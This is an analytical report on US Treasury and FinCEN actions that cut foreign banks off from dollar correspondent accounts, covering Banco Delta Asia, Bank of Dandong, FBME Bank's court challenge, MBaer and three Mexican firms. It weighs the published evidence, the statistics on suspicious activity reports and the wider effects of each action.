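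The two section 311 proposals can't have contributed much to this. The American military was blockading Iranian oil at the same time, and the period over which the rial's fall is measured may have begun months before the campaign. The proposal about United Bank Limited came only on the day the Treasury published its 100-day results. The Treasury says Iran has loaded no oil since August 25, three days before FinCEN made its proposal about Banque Misr.

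## North Korea: Banco Delta Asia in 2005 and Bank of Dandong in 2017

When Stuart Levey began warning bankers about Iran in 2006, they had a recent example of what the Treasury could do to a bank. In September 2005, FinCEN found Banco Delta Asia to be "of primary money laundering concern" under section 311 and proposed to ban it from American correspondent accounts. The bank was family-owned and based in Macau, the Chinese casino territory near Hong Kong. It was the fourth-smallest commercial bank there, with about 340 employees and eight branches, one of them in a casino.

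According to FinCEN's *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial Institution* (2005), the bank had served North Korean government agencies and front companies for more than 20 years. FinCEN alleged that North Korea paid the bank a fee for access with few questions asked, and that the bank handled most of the country's precious metal sales. Most seriously, it alleged that senior bank officials accepted large cash deposits that included counterfeit dollars and agreed to circulate the counterfeit notes.

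The finding contains almost no payment data. FinCEN attributes its main claims to unnamed "sources" or calls them "widely reported", and its footnotes cite the BBC, the Washington Post and congressional researchers. FinCEN mentions "several multi-million dollar wire transfers" connected with alleged crime, but gives no dates, names or amounts. It doesn't say how many dollars the bank moved or what share was North Korean. FinCEN admitted that it was hard to tell how much of the bank's business was legitimate, but concluded that the illicit use outweighed that business, much as it did with Banque Misr UAE 21 years later.

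FinCEN may have known more than it published, since the Treasury can show classified evidence to a judge in private. The New York Times reported in 2007, in a passage that China Digital Times quotes, that the hard evidence came from criminal investigations that had traced money to Macau. If so, American investigators found the bank by investigating smugglers, rather than by looking for odd patterns in payment records.

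### Why the Treasury picked a small bank

David Asher, a former State Department official who helped design the action, called the bank a "symbolic target" in remarks that Lee (2007) quotes. He said that officials were trying to "kill the chicken to scare the monkeys", where the monkeys were big Chinese banks.

The bank's owner, Stanley Au, collected more remarks like this in his request to cancel the ban, *Petition of Mr. Stanley Au and Delta Asia Group (Holdings) Ltd* (2007). It quotes Asher as saying that the bank "had never been the main offender in Macao" and that officials had "voluminous" evidence of laundering at other banks there. Asher called the bank an easy target because its failure wouldn't bring down the financial system. Au also points out that American indictments from August 2005 described money laundering through other Macau banks, but none through his.

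Au obviously wanted to discredit the ban, but Asher was defending it. Local businesspeople gave a similar explanation in the Los Angeles Times article *No more gambling on North Korea*, describing Au as poorly connected in Beijing and the bank as expendable.

Asher's remarks suggest that Banco Delta Asia was not the Macau bank that laundered the most North Korean money. It was still a good choice if the Treasury wanted to frighten large Chinese banks without causing a financial crisis. For that purpose, officials needed to know only that the bank was small and had obvious North Korean business, and they hardly needed access to the dollar payment system to learn that.

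### A proposal about one bank cuts off a country

The Treasury announced its action on September 15. The next day, Hong Kong's banking regulator sent all the banks it supervised a letter, HKMA's *Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act* (2005), suggesting that they consider reporting any relationship with Banco Delta Asia to the authorities. Customers queued outside Banco Delta Asia's headquarters and withdrew $133 million in six days, about a third of all deposits. Macau's government took over the bank and, although the United States had not ordered a freeze, froze about 50 North Korean-linked accounts holding roughly $25 million.

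Other banks then began to drop North Korean customers. By April 2006, at least two dozen financial institutions had restricted or ended their North Korean business, according to *In the News*, a timeline by the National Committee on North Korea, an American group that favours engagement with the country. Nigel Cowie, a British banker who ran Daedong Credit Bank in Pyongyang, told the Los Angeles Times that the impact was "severe".

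All of this happened while the ban was still a proposal. FinCEN did not finalize it until March 2007, and by then the bank said it had no American correspondent accounts left. FinCEN could therefore accurately say that the ban would cost American banks very little.

The two dozen institutions had a financial reason to overcomply. A hypothetical bank in Singapore earns $200,000 a year from North Korean traders and $50 million a year from business that needs a New York account. If keeping the traders creates even a 1 percent chance of losing that account for a year, the expected loss is $500,000, so the bank should drop them. It could keep only the honest traders, but checking them costs money, and the bank might still get it wrong. If it drops an innocent importer, it loses a small fee and the Treasury doesn't object.

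The Treasury counted on foreign banks to comply voluntarily. In December 2005 it warned that North Korea might look for new banks and encouraged financial institutions worldwide to guard against it. In their *Joint Testimony* to Congress in April 2007, Treasury officials Glaser and Szubin called voluntary compliance by foreign banks a "force multiplier". They said the key to getting it was to target specific wrongdoers and publish the reasons.

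Although the order was specific, many banks treated the whole of North Korea as the risk, because FinCEN had told the world's bankers that they could lose access to dollars over North Korean business but not which North Korean customers were safe. Daniel Glaser, one of the two officials, told Congress that the action had been a sort of "shot heard 'round the world", according to Au. Au complained that the Treasury had used fear to get what it was unwilling to order openly, since American law still allowed banks to deal with North Korea. Glaser and Au described much the same mechanism but disagreed about whether it was a good thing.

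The freeze also affected people with no known part in any crime. About $7 million of the frozen money was associated with foreign account holders at Cowie's bank, which mostly served the small foreign community in Pyongyang. The Treasury reportedly considered about $12 million of the $25 million legitimate.

### What the bank's files showed

Macau's authorities had the accounting firm Ernst & Young review Banco Delta Asia's North Korean-linked accounts. The accountants finished in December 2005 and concluded that the bank had not put counterfeit dollars into circulation, as Sun Journal (2007) reported. A larger bank in Hong Kong had routinely screened the large cash deposits for fakes. The only counterfeits Banco Delta Asia had knowingly handled were 100 fake $100 bills in 1994, which it turned over to the local authorities.

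The accountants were more critical of the bank's other practices. According to the South China Morning Post's *Macau bank did not deal in fake notes*, staff often had little idea why customers were depositing large sums of cash, and the information was too poor to say with certainty whether money laundering had taken place.

FinCEN drew harsher conclusions in its final rule, *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network; Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (2007). It said the bank had failed to tell the accountants about several North Korean accounts, and that the accountants had warned that their findings were not a reliable audit. FinCEN found in the bank's documents that a customer linked to North Korea had deposited over $50 million in 2002, more than half of the bank's bulk cash that year. It also found that two related business customers had moved money for North Korean banks, partly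 to disguise where it came from, and that the bank had known about it.

However, when FinCEN summarized its 2005 finding in the final rule, it left out the claim that bank officials had agreed to circulate counterfeit money. This was the charge the accountants had contradicted most directly.

FinCEN wrote that its new conclusions came partly from classified sources but mainly from the accountants' review and the bank's own documents, both of which it got after it had acted against the bank. American officials had complained to Macau for years with little result. The threat to the bank's access to dollars got them more than 300,000 pages of its files, by Au's count, and a much better view of the bank than they had before.

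After the bank reported the fake notes in 1994, US agents came to ask about the accounts. Au says he offered to stop taking North Korean cash, but the agents asked him to continue because he was willing to cooperate and another bank might not be. Au is the only source for this. If he is right, the 2005 action cut off a source of information that the US government had once asked him to maintain.

### The money that no bank would touch

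For more than a year, North Korea refused to take part in talks on its nuclear programme because of the freeze, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. backs release of N. Korea funds*. In February 2007 it agreed to shut its Yongbyon reactor, on the understanding that Washington would resolve the bank issue. In March the Treasury announced a plan to move the $25 million to an account that North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank held at the Bank of China in Beijing, according to *Statement by DAS Glaser on the Disposition of DPRK-Related Funds*.

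The plan failed because no bank would accept the money directly from Banco Delta Asia. Wachovia, an American bank, reportedly considered accepting it in May but never did. North Korea could have collected the money in cash, but most analysts say it insisted on a bank transfer because it wanted to get back into the international financial system.

The US government eventually moved the money through its own central bank. Macau's monetary authority sent it to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in June. The Fed could accept it because the ban covered commercial banks but not their regulator, as NK Econ Watch's *North Korea Gets $25 Million Frozen by U.S. Probe* (2007) explains. The money then went to Russia's central bank, to a small bank in the Russian Far East, and to the Foreign Trade Bank's account on June 25. The US embassy in Moscow had to give Russia written assurances first, according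 to a leaked note in Scoop's *Cablegate*.

Moving the $25 million had taken more than three months, even though both governments wanted it moved. The Treasury could frighten banks in a day but had no quick way to reassure them. A bank that took the money as a favor to the State Department would still have accepted funds from a bank that the Treasury had just banned, and it couldn't be sure that later officials or prosecutors would take the favor into account.

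People still disagree about whether the action helped the nuclear negotiations. At a hearing of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in April 2007, Congressman Ed Royce said nothing else the United States had tried had been as dramatic. The freeze gave American negotiators something North Korea badly wanted. Hardliners such as John Bolton thought the negotiators should never have given it back.

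McGlynn (2007), by contrast, argues in *Financial Sanctions & North Korea* that the financial sanctions stymied the talks. The dates support at least part of this. The Treasury announced its action against Banco Delta Asia four days before North Korea and five other countries agreed on a statement of principles for ending the North's nuclear programme. The six countries took another 17 months to agree on the first steps, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in the meantime. Even after that agreement, North Korea missed the April 2007 deadline to start closing its reactor while it waited for its money from the bank.

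The United States therefore used much of its leverage to bring North Korea back to talks that the North had left because of the freeze. The talks might have stalled anyway. But the freeze did not stop the nuclear test, and it's hard to credit the freeze with the reactor deal without also blaming it for some of the delay.

### Bank of Dandong

Twelve years later, FinCEN proposed cutting off another small bank, Bank of Dandong, this time using payment figures. The bank is in a Chinese city on the North Korean border and ranked 148th of 196 financial institutions in China's banking sector. FinCEN's notice in the Federal Register (2017) relied partly on data from American banks.

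| | Banco Delta Asia, 2005 finding | Bank of Dandong, 2017 finding |
|---|---|---|
| Payments through US accounts | Not given | Over $2.5 billion, May 2012 to May 2015 |
| Customer payments within that total | Not given | At least $786 million |
| Share tied to sanctioned North Korean parties | Not given | At least 17 percent of customer transactions |
| North Korean clients | Mostly unnamed front companies | A named bank, and a front for a named arms dealer |
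| Main published evidence | Unnamed sources and press reports | US banks' payment data, with other public and non-public information |

The 17 percent covers transactions by companies that had dealt with sanctioned North Korean parties or acted for them. It could include payments unrelated to North Korea, such as a payment by one of these companies for machine parts from Germany. But FinCEN said "at least" 17 percent and expected that there were more front companies it hadn't identified. FinCEN didn't say whether it measured the share by value or by number of transactions. If it was by value, the suspect companies moved about $134 million in three years.

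One trading company, Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development, accounted for about $56 million. The company owned a minority stake in Bank of Dandong until December 2016, three months after the United States sanctioned the company for acting for a North Korean bank.

The 17 percent figure is flawed, but it is a share of payments, which FinCEN didn't publish for Banque Misr UAE, and it makes it easier to see how the ban could affect legitimate customers. FinCEN had identified no such link for as much as 83 percent of the customer transactions, and it acknowledged that the payments "could be indicative of legitimate business activity". It responded that the bank could serve honest customers through its accounts in euros, yen and other currencies, but the front companies could presumably use those accounts too.

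The payment data were also two years old when FinCEN published the finding, and it relied on other information for more recent activity. It said Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation, a sanctioned North Korean bank, had placed a representative inside Bank of Dandong by 2012 and still had several accounts there in early 2016. The North Korean bank had opened a direct correspondent relationship with Bank of Dandong in about 2013, when another Chinese bank ended a similar one. The first Chinese bank's decision to cut off the customer seems to have relocated the business to a less careful bank.

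FinCEN had much better evidence in 2017 than in 2005, but its action against Bank of Dandong was still partly a warning to others. The U.S. Treasury Department called it an "emphatic message". FinCEN finalized the ban that November and was still renewing the ban's paperwork requirements in July 2023 (FinCEN, 2023). In August 2020, FinCEN withdrew its finding on Banco Delta Asia but said it would reassess the bank (*Withdrawal of the Notice of Finding Involving Banco Delta Asia SARL (BDA)*).

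### What outsiders found in trade records

The American research group C4ADS tried to map North Korea's business partners without access to bank data. Its analysts used customs records, company registers and shipping data, most of which anyone can look up or buy.

*In China's Shadow* (2016), a study co-written by South Korea's Asan Institute, traced more than $500 million in trade with North Korea between 2011 and 2015 to the Liaoning Hongxiang Group, whose subsidiary partly owned Bank of Dandong. The US government sanctioned that subsidiary and unsealed criminal charges against it in September 2016, within days of the study's release. But the study didn't start the case. Prosecutors had found the company by other means, and a judge had signed the criminal complaint on August 3.

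For *Risky Business* (2017), C4ADS counted 5,233 Chinese companies that had traded with North Korea between 2013 and 2016, and found that the ten largest importers handled roughly 30 percent of China's imports from the country in 2016. In theory, cutting off a few large firms in such a concentrated network should do a lot of damage. The study singled out the trader Sun Sidong, whose company, Dandong Dongyuan Industrial, had sent about $28 million in goods to North Korea. OFAC sanctioned Sun and the company that November, five months after the study came out. Its announcement cited the value and type of goods the company had exported, the sort of information C4ADS had used.

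Open records therefore worked quite well for finding important companies. They are a poor substitute for payment data in choosing which bank to cut off, because a customs record shows who shipped the coal but usually not which bank handled the money. They also miss smuggled goods, and much of the trade they show was legal at the time. Hongxiang's $500 million in trade made it worth investigating, but prosecutors needed financial records to show that it had moved dollars for a sanctioned bank through front companies.

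### How North Korea kept paying

North Korean business began leaving Macau soon after the 2005 action against Banco Delta Asia. By April 2006, a North Korean trading company had closed its headquarters near the bank, and most of its staff had moved across the border to the Chinese city of Zhuhai, business sources told the Los Angeles Times.

The UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea described the longer-term result in two reports, which FinCEN summarized in the Bank of Dandong notice. In 2016 the panel reported that sanctions had significantly isolated North Korean banks, but that front companies, often registered by people from third countries, were still getting payments through correspondent accounts in the United States and Europe. These payments did not match any movement of goods. In 2017 the panel added that North Korean trading companies were opening accounts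 abroad and using them to provide banking services, including holding deposits and giving other North Koreans indirect access to correspondent accounts. FinCEN had found two Banco Delta Asia customers doing something very similar a decade earlier.

The pressure forced North Korea to give up most of its open banking relationships and pay middlemen, but it did not shut the country out of the dollar system. In May 2020, American prosecutors unsealed charges accusing 28 North Koreans and five Chinese citizens of moving at least $2.5 billion through more than 250 front companies. The defendants allegedly worked for the Foreign Trade Bank, which had received the $25 million from Macau in 2007.

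## FBME Bank: transaction reports tested in court

FBME Bank sued FinCEN in the federal district court in Washington, whereas Stanley Au had petitioned FinCEN itself to cancel the ban on Banco Delta Asia. As far as the judge knew, nobody had challenged a section 311 rule in court before. The case ran from August 2015 to April 2017, and FinCEN had to explain in public how it draws conclusions about a bank from suspicious activity reports (SARs).

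FBME started in Cyprus in 1982 as the Federal Bank of the Middle East. It moved its legal home to the Cayman Islands and then to Tanzania. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Against FBME Bank Ltd* (2016) puts its assets at $2 billion. At that size, the bank was widely regarded as Tanzania's largest, but it had only four branches there and did more than 90 percent of its business in Cyprus.

In July 2014 FinCEN found FBME to be of primary money laundering concern and proposed to ban it from American correspondent accounts. FinCEN said that one customer had received hundreds of thousands of dollars from a Hezbollah financier, and that another was a front for a sanctioned Syrian weapons research centre. It also said that at least 71 companies and other entities had used the bank's Cyprus address in their payments, which hid where they were.

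FinCEN also used totals to show that the problem went beyond a few customers. It counted at least 4,500 suspicious wire transfers, worth at least $875 million, through American correspondent accounts between November 2006 and March 2013. For the year to April 2014, it counted at least $387 million in transfers with signs of money laundering. Both totals came from SARs that other banks had filed on payments involving FBME.

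The proposal alone led American banks to close FBME's accounts and banks elsewhere to suspend its dollar accounts, which FBME said held about $800 million. Within days, the central banks of Cyprus and Tanzania put their own administrators in charge of FBME.

### Why the judge blocked the first ban

FinCEN finalized the ban in July 2015, and FBME sued nine days later. In *FBME Bank Ltd. et al v. Lew et al*, Judge Christopher Cooper (2015) blocked the ban the day before it was due to take effect.

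Cooper had to decide only whether FinCEN had considered the relevant evidence and given a rational explanation, not whether FBME was innocent. Section 311 requires only that "reasonable grounds exist for concluding" that a bank is of primary money laundering concern, and judges largely defer to the agency on national security, as they do with OFAC's listings. Cooper had read both the secret and the public evidence, and saw no reason to second-guess FinCEN's conclusion.

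He objected to how FinCEN had reached it. FinCEN had relied on unclassified documents it never showed FBME, including an article about a dubious transfer from an Italian political party and a blog post linking the bank to fake antivirus software. FinCEN had also failed to explain why it couldn't let FBME keep its accounts under conditions, an option in section 311.

FinCEN asked for a chance to fix these problems. It released the unclassified documents, took comments for another 60 days and issued a second ban in March 2016. This time it considered imposing conditions instead of a ban, but rejected them because they would depend on FBME to report honestly. FinCEN considered the same option in its 2026 notice on Banque Misr UAE, so the ruling may still affect how it writes these notices.

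### The evidence FBME never saw

American agencies must usually show the public the main facts behind their rules, but Section 311 lets FinCEN use classified evidence and show it only to the judge. FBME couldn't see the individual suspicious activity reports either, only FinCEN's totals and general descriptions.

This made some accusations very hard to answer. FinCEN didn't name the customer it called a Syrian front company. FBME tried to respond anyway, but FinCEN said the bank had identified the wrong customer.

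The second ban also contained a new accusation, that FBME employees "took various measures to obscure information" in late 2014. FBME learned of this only when it was too late to comment. In *FBME Bank Ltd. v. Lew* (2016), Judge Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that FinCEN should have disclosed the accusation earlier but that the mistake was harmless. He had seen the supporting evidence and didn't think any reply from FBME would have mattered. He also noted that FBME hadn't said what its reply would have been, though FBME didn't know which incident FinCEN meant.

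FBME's lawyers later found emails showing that a FinCEN official had received a confidential report on the bank from the Central Bank of Cyprus in February 2015. FBME had accused the central bank of decades of hostility. Cooper thought FinCEN was unlikely to have ignored the report, but accepted that FinCEN could have treated it as classified because a foreign government had supplied it in confidence. FinCEN told him privately whether the report was in its secret file, and he didn't reveal the answer.

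A judge who reads the secret file can tell whether an agency has any evidence, but is much less likely to notice that an analyst has confused two companies with similar names, a mistake someone at the bank might spot quickly. FinCEN's view of FBME had at least some independent support, because Ernst & Young and KPMG, auditors the bank itself had hired, had found repeated weaknesses in how it checked its customers.

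### Are 4,500 suspicious transfers a lot?

FBME had more success attacking the SAR totals. It argued that banks file SARs on many innocent payments because the threshold for filing is deliberately low. It also said the 4,500 transfers were only 0.55 percent of its transfers in the period and 0.81 percent of their dollar value. FinCEN had given no figures for similar banks and no level it considered normal.

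Suppose that American banks mistakenly report one in every 1,000 innocent payments, and that two foreign banks each have 1,000 reported payments in a year.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments through American banks | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Payments reported as suspicious | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of payments reported | 5 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Reports to expect if every payment is innocent | 20 | 1,000 |

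Bank A almost certainly has a problem, because false alarms would explain only about 20 of its reports. Bank B could be completely clean. Anyone who saw only the number of reports would think the two banks were equally suspicious.

FBME's percentages imply that it made roughly 820,000 transfers in the period. If American banks mistakenly reported one innocent transfer in 1,000, about 820 of the 4,500 would be false alarms, and the rest would count against FBME. If they mistakenly reported one in 200, about 4,100 would be false alarms. Neither FinCEN nor FBME gave an error rate, so the total doesn't show how many were false alarms. FinCEN also complained that FBME had offered no evidence for its percentages. If FBME counted transfers that never passed through an American bank, then American banks reported more than 0.55 percent of the transfers they handled.

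Reports can also rise when nothing at the bank has changed. Say that a third bank, Bank C, normally has 100 reported payments a year. A newspaper then links it to a smuggler, and its nervous correspondents start reporting payments they would not have reported before. The next year there are 400 reported payments, although Bank C's customers are behaving as they always have. If an agency treats the increase as new evidence and announces an investigation, the correspondents will probably file even more reports.

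The figures for FBME stop three months before the proposal, so FinCEN's own publicity can't have inflated them. But FBME suggested that they may have risen because Cyprus limited withdrawals during its 2013 banking crisis. Customers who took out the maximum every day could look as if they were splitting up a large sum to avoid notice, a common sign of money laundering. FinCEN's totals average about $11 million a month up to March 2013 and about $30 million a month in the following year. The two totals may not count the same kinds of payment, so the true increase could be smaller. FBME's explanation would have been stronger if reports about other Cypriot banks had jumped too.

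In September 2016 Cooper ruled that FinCEN hadn't properly answered these points, and called part of its response "hollow generalities". He told FinCEN to justify its use of the totals, but didn't order it to compare FBME with other banks. It could, for instance, explain why it didn't need a comparison or couldn't provide one. He didn't strike down the second ban, but kept it on hold until FinCEN replied.

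### FinCEN's answer

FinCEN replied in December with a three-page notice, *Supplemental Information Regarding the Final Rule Imposing the Fifth Special Measure* (2016), saying it had used the suspicious activity reports mainly for the conduct they described, such as shell companies moving large sums for no apparent business reason. This is its best argument, because many detailed reports of that kind are much stronger evidence than the same number of automatic alerts, whatever percentage of payments they represent.

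FinCEN also said that it cared about the absolute amount of suspicious money, because hundreds of millions of dollars could do serious harm even if they were a small part of a bank's business. Judging banks by percentages would indeed let large banks move large suspicious sums, but the absolute amount is a better guide to the possible harm than to how careless the bank is. Ten years later, FinCEN used a relative measure when it compared Banque Misr UAE's suspected Iranian business with the bank's assets.

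FinCEN worried that banks and criminals would stay just below any benchmark it published. That is a good reason not to publish one, but it doesn't explain why FinCEN couldn't have shown Cooper a comparison in private, as it did with its classified evidence.

Finally, FinCEN argued that the SARs probably understated the problem, because FBME had evaded controls and its employees had hidden information. This may well have been right, but it makes the figures nearly impossible for a bank to rebut, since even a low number of reports can be taken as a sign of concealment. FinCEN therefore needed independent evidence of evasion. Some of its evidence was public, but the claim about employees in late 2014 rested on evidence FBME had never seen.

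In *FBME Bank Ltd. v. Mnuchin* (2017), Judge Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted FinCEN's answers. He criticized part of its response about the Cypriot crisis, but agreed that most of the data came from before the crisis. He treated whether to use a benchmark as a policy choice for FinCEN.

In September Cooper called the totals "important cornerstones" of FinCEN's analysis, but by April he accepted that they were "not even central" to it. FinCEN won partly by persuading him of this, so the case never established whether 4,500 suspicious transfers were a lot for a bank like FBME.

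### Winning in court without a correspondent bank

Cooper lifted his hold on the ban on April 14, 2017. Two weeks later, an appeals court refused to restore the hold, according to FinCEN's *Update Regarding Imposition of Fifth Special Measure against FBME Bank, Ltd*. The ban had taken 33 months to come into force, and for nearly all that time FBME was unable to do normal dollar business. Tanzania's central bank revoked its licence that May.

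Cooper blocked the first ban in 2015, reasoning that this would do the government very little harm because FBME's correspondent banks had already cut it off. The government agreed that they were unlikely to come back and called the idea that an injunction would change their minds "highly speculative".

If FBME had won outright, Cooper could have cancelled the ban, but he couldn't have ordered a New York bank to open an account for FBME. A correspondent that had dropped FBME out of caution would still have known that FinCEN suspected the bank and could try again with a better explanation. A court victory can improve FinCEN's next notice, but it probably comes too late to save the bank that wins. A bank may have a better chance with FinCEN itself, which once withdrew a proposal against a Latvian bank after the bank overhauled its controls.

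FinCEN can also withdraw a finding too late to help the bank. It made a similar finding against Banca Privada d'Andorra in March 2015, and the Andorran authorities took over the bank almost at once. FinCEN later withdrew the finding, saying the takeover had removed the threat, but did not admit a mistake. The bank's majority shareholders sued. In *Cicero v. Lew* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that FinCEN had never completed the process it started. The courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the finding had been justified. Money Laundering News reports that the shareholders also lost their appeal.

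On February 26, 2026, FinCEN proposed to cut off MBaer Merchant Bank, a small private bank in Zurich, and the Treasury accused it of moving more than $100 million for people tied to Iran and Russia, according to The Local's *Switzerland shuts bank accused of Iran, Russia ties* (2026). The next day MBaer dropped a legal appeal in Switzerland and went into liquidation.

The appeal was against a decision by the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA (2026), which had withdrawn MBaer's licence three weeks earlier and found that the bank had helped clients get around asset freezes. A Swiss court had put the decision on hold and barred FINMA from announcing it. The law firm Willkie (2026) says MBaer dropped the appeal in response to FinCEN's threat. MBaer might have lost anyway, and FINMA's decision is some evidence that FinCEN had chosen a bank with real problems, but FinCEN's proposal ended the Swiss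 case before a court could decide it.

It isn't clear how FinCEN found MBaer. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding MBaer Merchant Bank AG* (2026) cites "public and non-public information", and its allegations about Venezuelan corruption rely heavily on press reports. In August, finews.ch called the American accusations vague in *MBaer Merchant Bank* (2026) and said nobody would explain what had drawn attention to such a small bank.

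By November the bank had set aside about 77 million francs, almost 67 million of it for the liquidation, which nearly wiped out the shareholders' equity, as finews.com reported in *MBaer* (2026). The liquidation plan runs until 2035, according to finews.ch's *MBaer* (2026). With no bank left to defend, probably no one will ask an American judge to look at FinCEN's evidence.

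## Three Mexican financial firms cut off in 2025

On June 25, 2025, FinCEN issued final orders against three Mexican firms, the commercial banks CIBanco and Intercam and the brokerage Vector, accusing them of moving money for cartels that traffic fentanyl. The firms had no chance to argue their case first, whereas FBME had a year to argue with FinCEN before its first ban.

These were the first orders under section 2313a, which Congress created in April 2024 as part of the FEND Off Fentanyl Act. The standard of proof is the same as in section 311, but the laundering must be connected with illicit opioid trafficking. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explain that the agency can act faster than under section 311, by issuing an order without a proposal or comment period, and can impose a broader ban. This ban, a sixth special measure, covers any transfer of funds to or from the firm,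 including cryptocurrency, whether or not a correspondent account is involved.

FinCEN used the sixth measure against all three firms. An American institution that breaks the ban faces a fine of at least twice the value of the payment, up to about $1.8 million. The orders did not freeze any assets. They covered only the firms' Mexican operations, so they did not apply to Intercam's bank in Puerto Rico.

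FinCEN announced the ban 26 days before it was due to start on July 21. FinCEN had consulted eight federal agencies, none of which objected. It invited CIBanco to send any relevant information through the contact page on FinCEN's website.

### What the orders cite

Most of the published evidence concerns the chemicals, called precursors, that Mexican cartels use to make fentanyl. These chemicals come mainly from China. FinCEN looked for payments by Mexican companies that had bought precursors, and for payments to Chinese companies that had shipped them. It also cited transfers by cash couriers and by a corrupt official's business.

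| | CIBanco | Intercam | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size in Mexico | 20th-largest bank | 25th-largest bank | Ninth-largest brokerage |
| Assets, December 2024 | $7.04 billion | $4.04 billion | $10.67 billion, held for clients |
| Transfers cited | About $102 million | About $19 million | About $60 million |
| Years they cover | 2016 to 2024 | 2016 to 2024 | 2013 to 2023 |
| Largest item | Over $100 million, one company | Over $8 million, one company | Over $40 million, one company |
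| Total without it | About $2.5 million | About $11 million | About $20 million |

The totals are sums of the amounts in the orders. FinCEN calls these amounts examples, so it presumably has more.

Nearly all of CIBanco's total depends on one unnamed Mexican company. According to FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Prohibiting Certain Transmittals of Funds Involving CIBanco S.A*, a broker for the Jalisco cartel arranged an order of dimethyl carbonate for this company in mid-2019. Between 2022 and 2024, the company was involved in more than 150 transfers through CIBanco with industrial firms in places like Taiwan and Switzerland. Dimethyl carbonate is a common industrial solvent, and FinCEN doesn't say what the $100 million paid for. The company could be a cartel front or a large manufacturer that once took a delivery for the wrong person.

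Another CIBanco customer sent over 150 transfers, averaging less than $900 each and totaling a little over $130,000, to industrial companies in Mexico and the United States. The clearest evidence against CIBanco concerns an employee's conduct rather than a pattern of payments. FinCEN alleges that in 2023 the employee knowingly helped to open an account meant to launder $10 million for a member of the Gulf Cartel. This isn't in the table because FinCEN doesn't say how much money passed through the account.

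The case against Intercam is stronger. One customer was importing chemicals through American ports, and since 2022 authorities had seized over 300 tons of precursors bound for that customer. FinCEN also describes a suspected courier who made 627 cash machine deposits in Southern California, worth about $2.6 million, and wired about $1.9 million of the money to an Intercam account. American banks could see the deposits and the wires, but not the meeting in late 2022 where, FinCEN says, Intercam executives discussed laundering schemes with suspected members of the Jalisco cartel.

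The largest set of transactions cited against Vector is old and has a weak link to opioids. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Prohibiting Certain Transmittals of Funds Involving Vector* (2025) cites over $40 million in transactions with a business controlled by Genaro García Luna, once Mexico's top law enforcement official. An American jury convicted García Luna in 2023 of taking bribes from the Sinaloa Cartel between 2001 and 2012, but the drug charges involved cocaine. The transactions ended in 2019, six years before the order. FinCEN still concluded that they "likely facilitated illicit opioid trafficking".

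These sums are small for firms of this size. FinCEN cited $102 million in suspect money at CIBanco over nine years. Banque Misr's UAE branches, which have slightly fewer assets, handled about five times that amount in one year.

The orders don't give the firms' total payments, so outsiders can't work out what share looked suspicious. Suppose Intercam's customers sent and received $10 billion a year across borders, a plausible figure for a bank that specialised in foreign exchange. The $19 million would then be about 0.02 percent of nine years' payments. FinCEN wrote that a "significant proportion of illicit financial activity" outweighed CIBanco's legitimate business, but it never published the proportion.

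### First and second place in a ranking

FinCEN compared Mexican banks and brokerages by analysing references to them in non-public information from 2022 to 2024 and weighting the results by each firm's assets. Intercam ranked first and Vector second, which FinCEN took as a sign of weak controls. The order against CIBanco doesn't mention the ranking, so it isn't clear where CIBanco ranked or why FinCEN chose it.

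This is more than FinCEN offered in the FBME case, where it refused to compare the bank with others. It uses the same idea as the ratio FinCEN applied to Banque Misr UAE a year later, and has the same weakness. A reference is presumably a mention in something like a suspicious activity report. Intercam specialised in sending money abroad, so it could have topped the list partly because it made many payments for its size, even if its customers were no worse than anyone else's.

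Vector is hard to place on the same scale because a brokerage's custodial assets belong to its clients, and FinCEN doesn't say which figure it used.

Older evidence against Intercam didn't depend on the ranking. FinCEN warned Mexico's banking regulator, the CNBV, about the bank in 2015. The CNBV fined Intercam for 14 offences committed between 2013 and 2017, and several American institutions had closed its accounts over compliance concerns.

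### Mexico asks for proof

All three firms denied the accusations. Mexico's finance ministry said it had asked the Treasury for evidence and received only records of transfers to legally registered Chinese companies. It added that these companies did business with more than 300 Mexican firms through ten Mexican financial institutions. President Claudia Sheinbaum said the United States had provided no proof of money laundering.

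The ministry's point about the ten institutions is a good one, because if most of Mexico's large banks carry payments to these suppliers, finding such payments at Intercam doesn't show that Intercam is unusual. But it doesn't rebut the allegations about the executives or the CIBanco employee, and the ministry had an interest in defending banks that its own regulators supervised.

In its public list of questions and answers, the Treasury's FinCEN added little, repeating that the firms had played "vital roles" in laundering money for the cartels and referring readers to the orders.

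Mexican regulators did find faults at the firms. In July the CNBV announced 53 fines on the three firms, totalling 185 million pesos (about $10 million), although Vector denied that it had been sanctioned (Palacios, Cruz and Mendoza, *Vector Casa de Bolsa también negó que CNBV la sancionó*, 2025). Weak controls make FinCEN's suspicions more plausible, though they are far from proof that the firms handled cartel money. In an opinion column, *Enfoque parcial de EU en acusaciones a financieras mexicanas*, Cilia López (2025) called the American approach partial but said that Mexico's regulators also owed the public an explanation.

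From the accusations to October 2026, the CNBV imposed almost 1.7 billion pesos in fines across the financial system, well beyond the three firms, according to unomasuno's *CNBV impone multas por mil 689 millones de pesos a sector financiero*.

### The firms come apart before the ban

The CNBV took temporary control of all three firms within two days of the announcement, Mexico Business News reported. Visa cut CIBanco off from its international network by July 1, so the bank's cards stopped working abroad three weeks before the ban was due to start. In *FinCEN*, Leyva (2026) described the following months as a gradual "financial blackout", with restrictions on transfers and growing isolation from American banks.

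FinCEN postponed the ban twice, first to September 4 and then to October 20, citing Mexico's takeover of the firms. With the extensions, the process took nearly four months, close to the five months it took to finalize the rule on Al-Huda Bank. FinCEN could have used that time to take comments on a proposal.

On August 17, CIBanco sued in federal court in Washington. It argued that the order amounted to a "death penalty" and was too vague to rebut, according to Bloomberg Law's *CIBanco Says Treasury Opioid Order Will Destroy Its Business* (2025). FBME had made much the same complaint and had some success at first.

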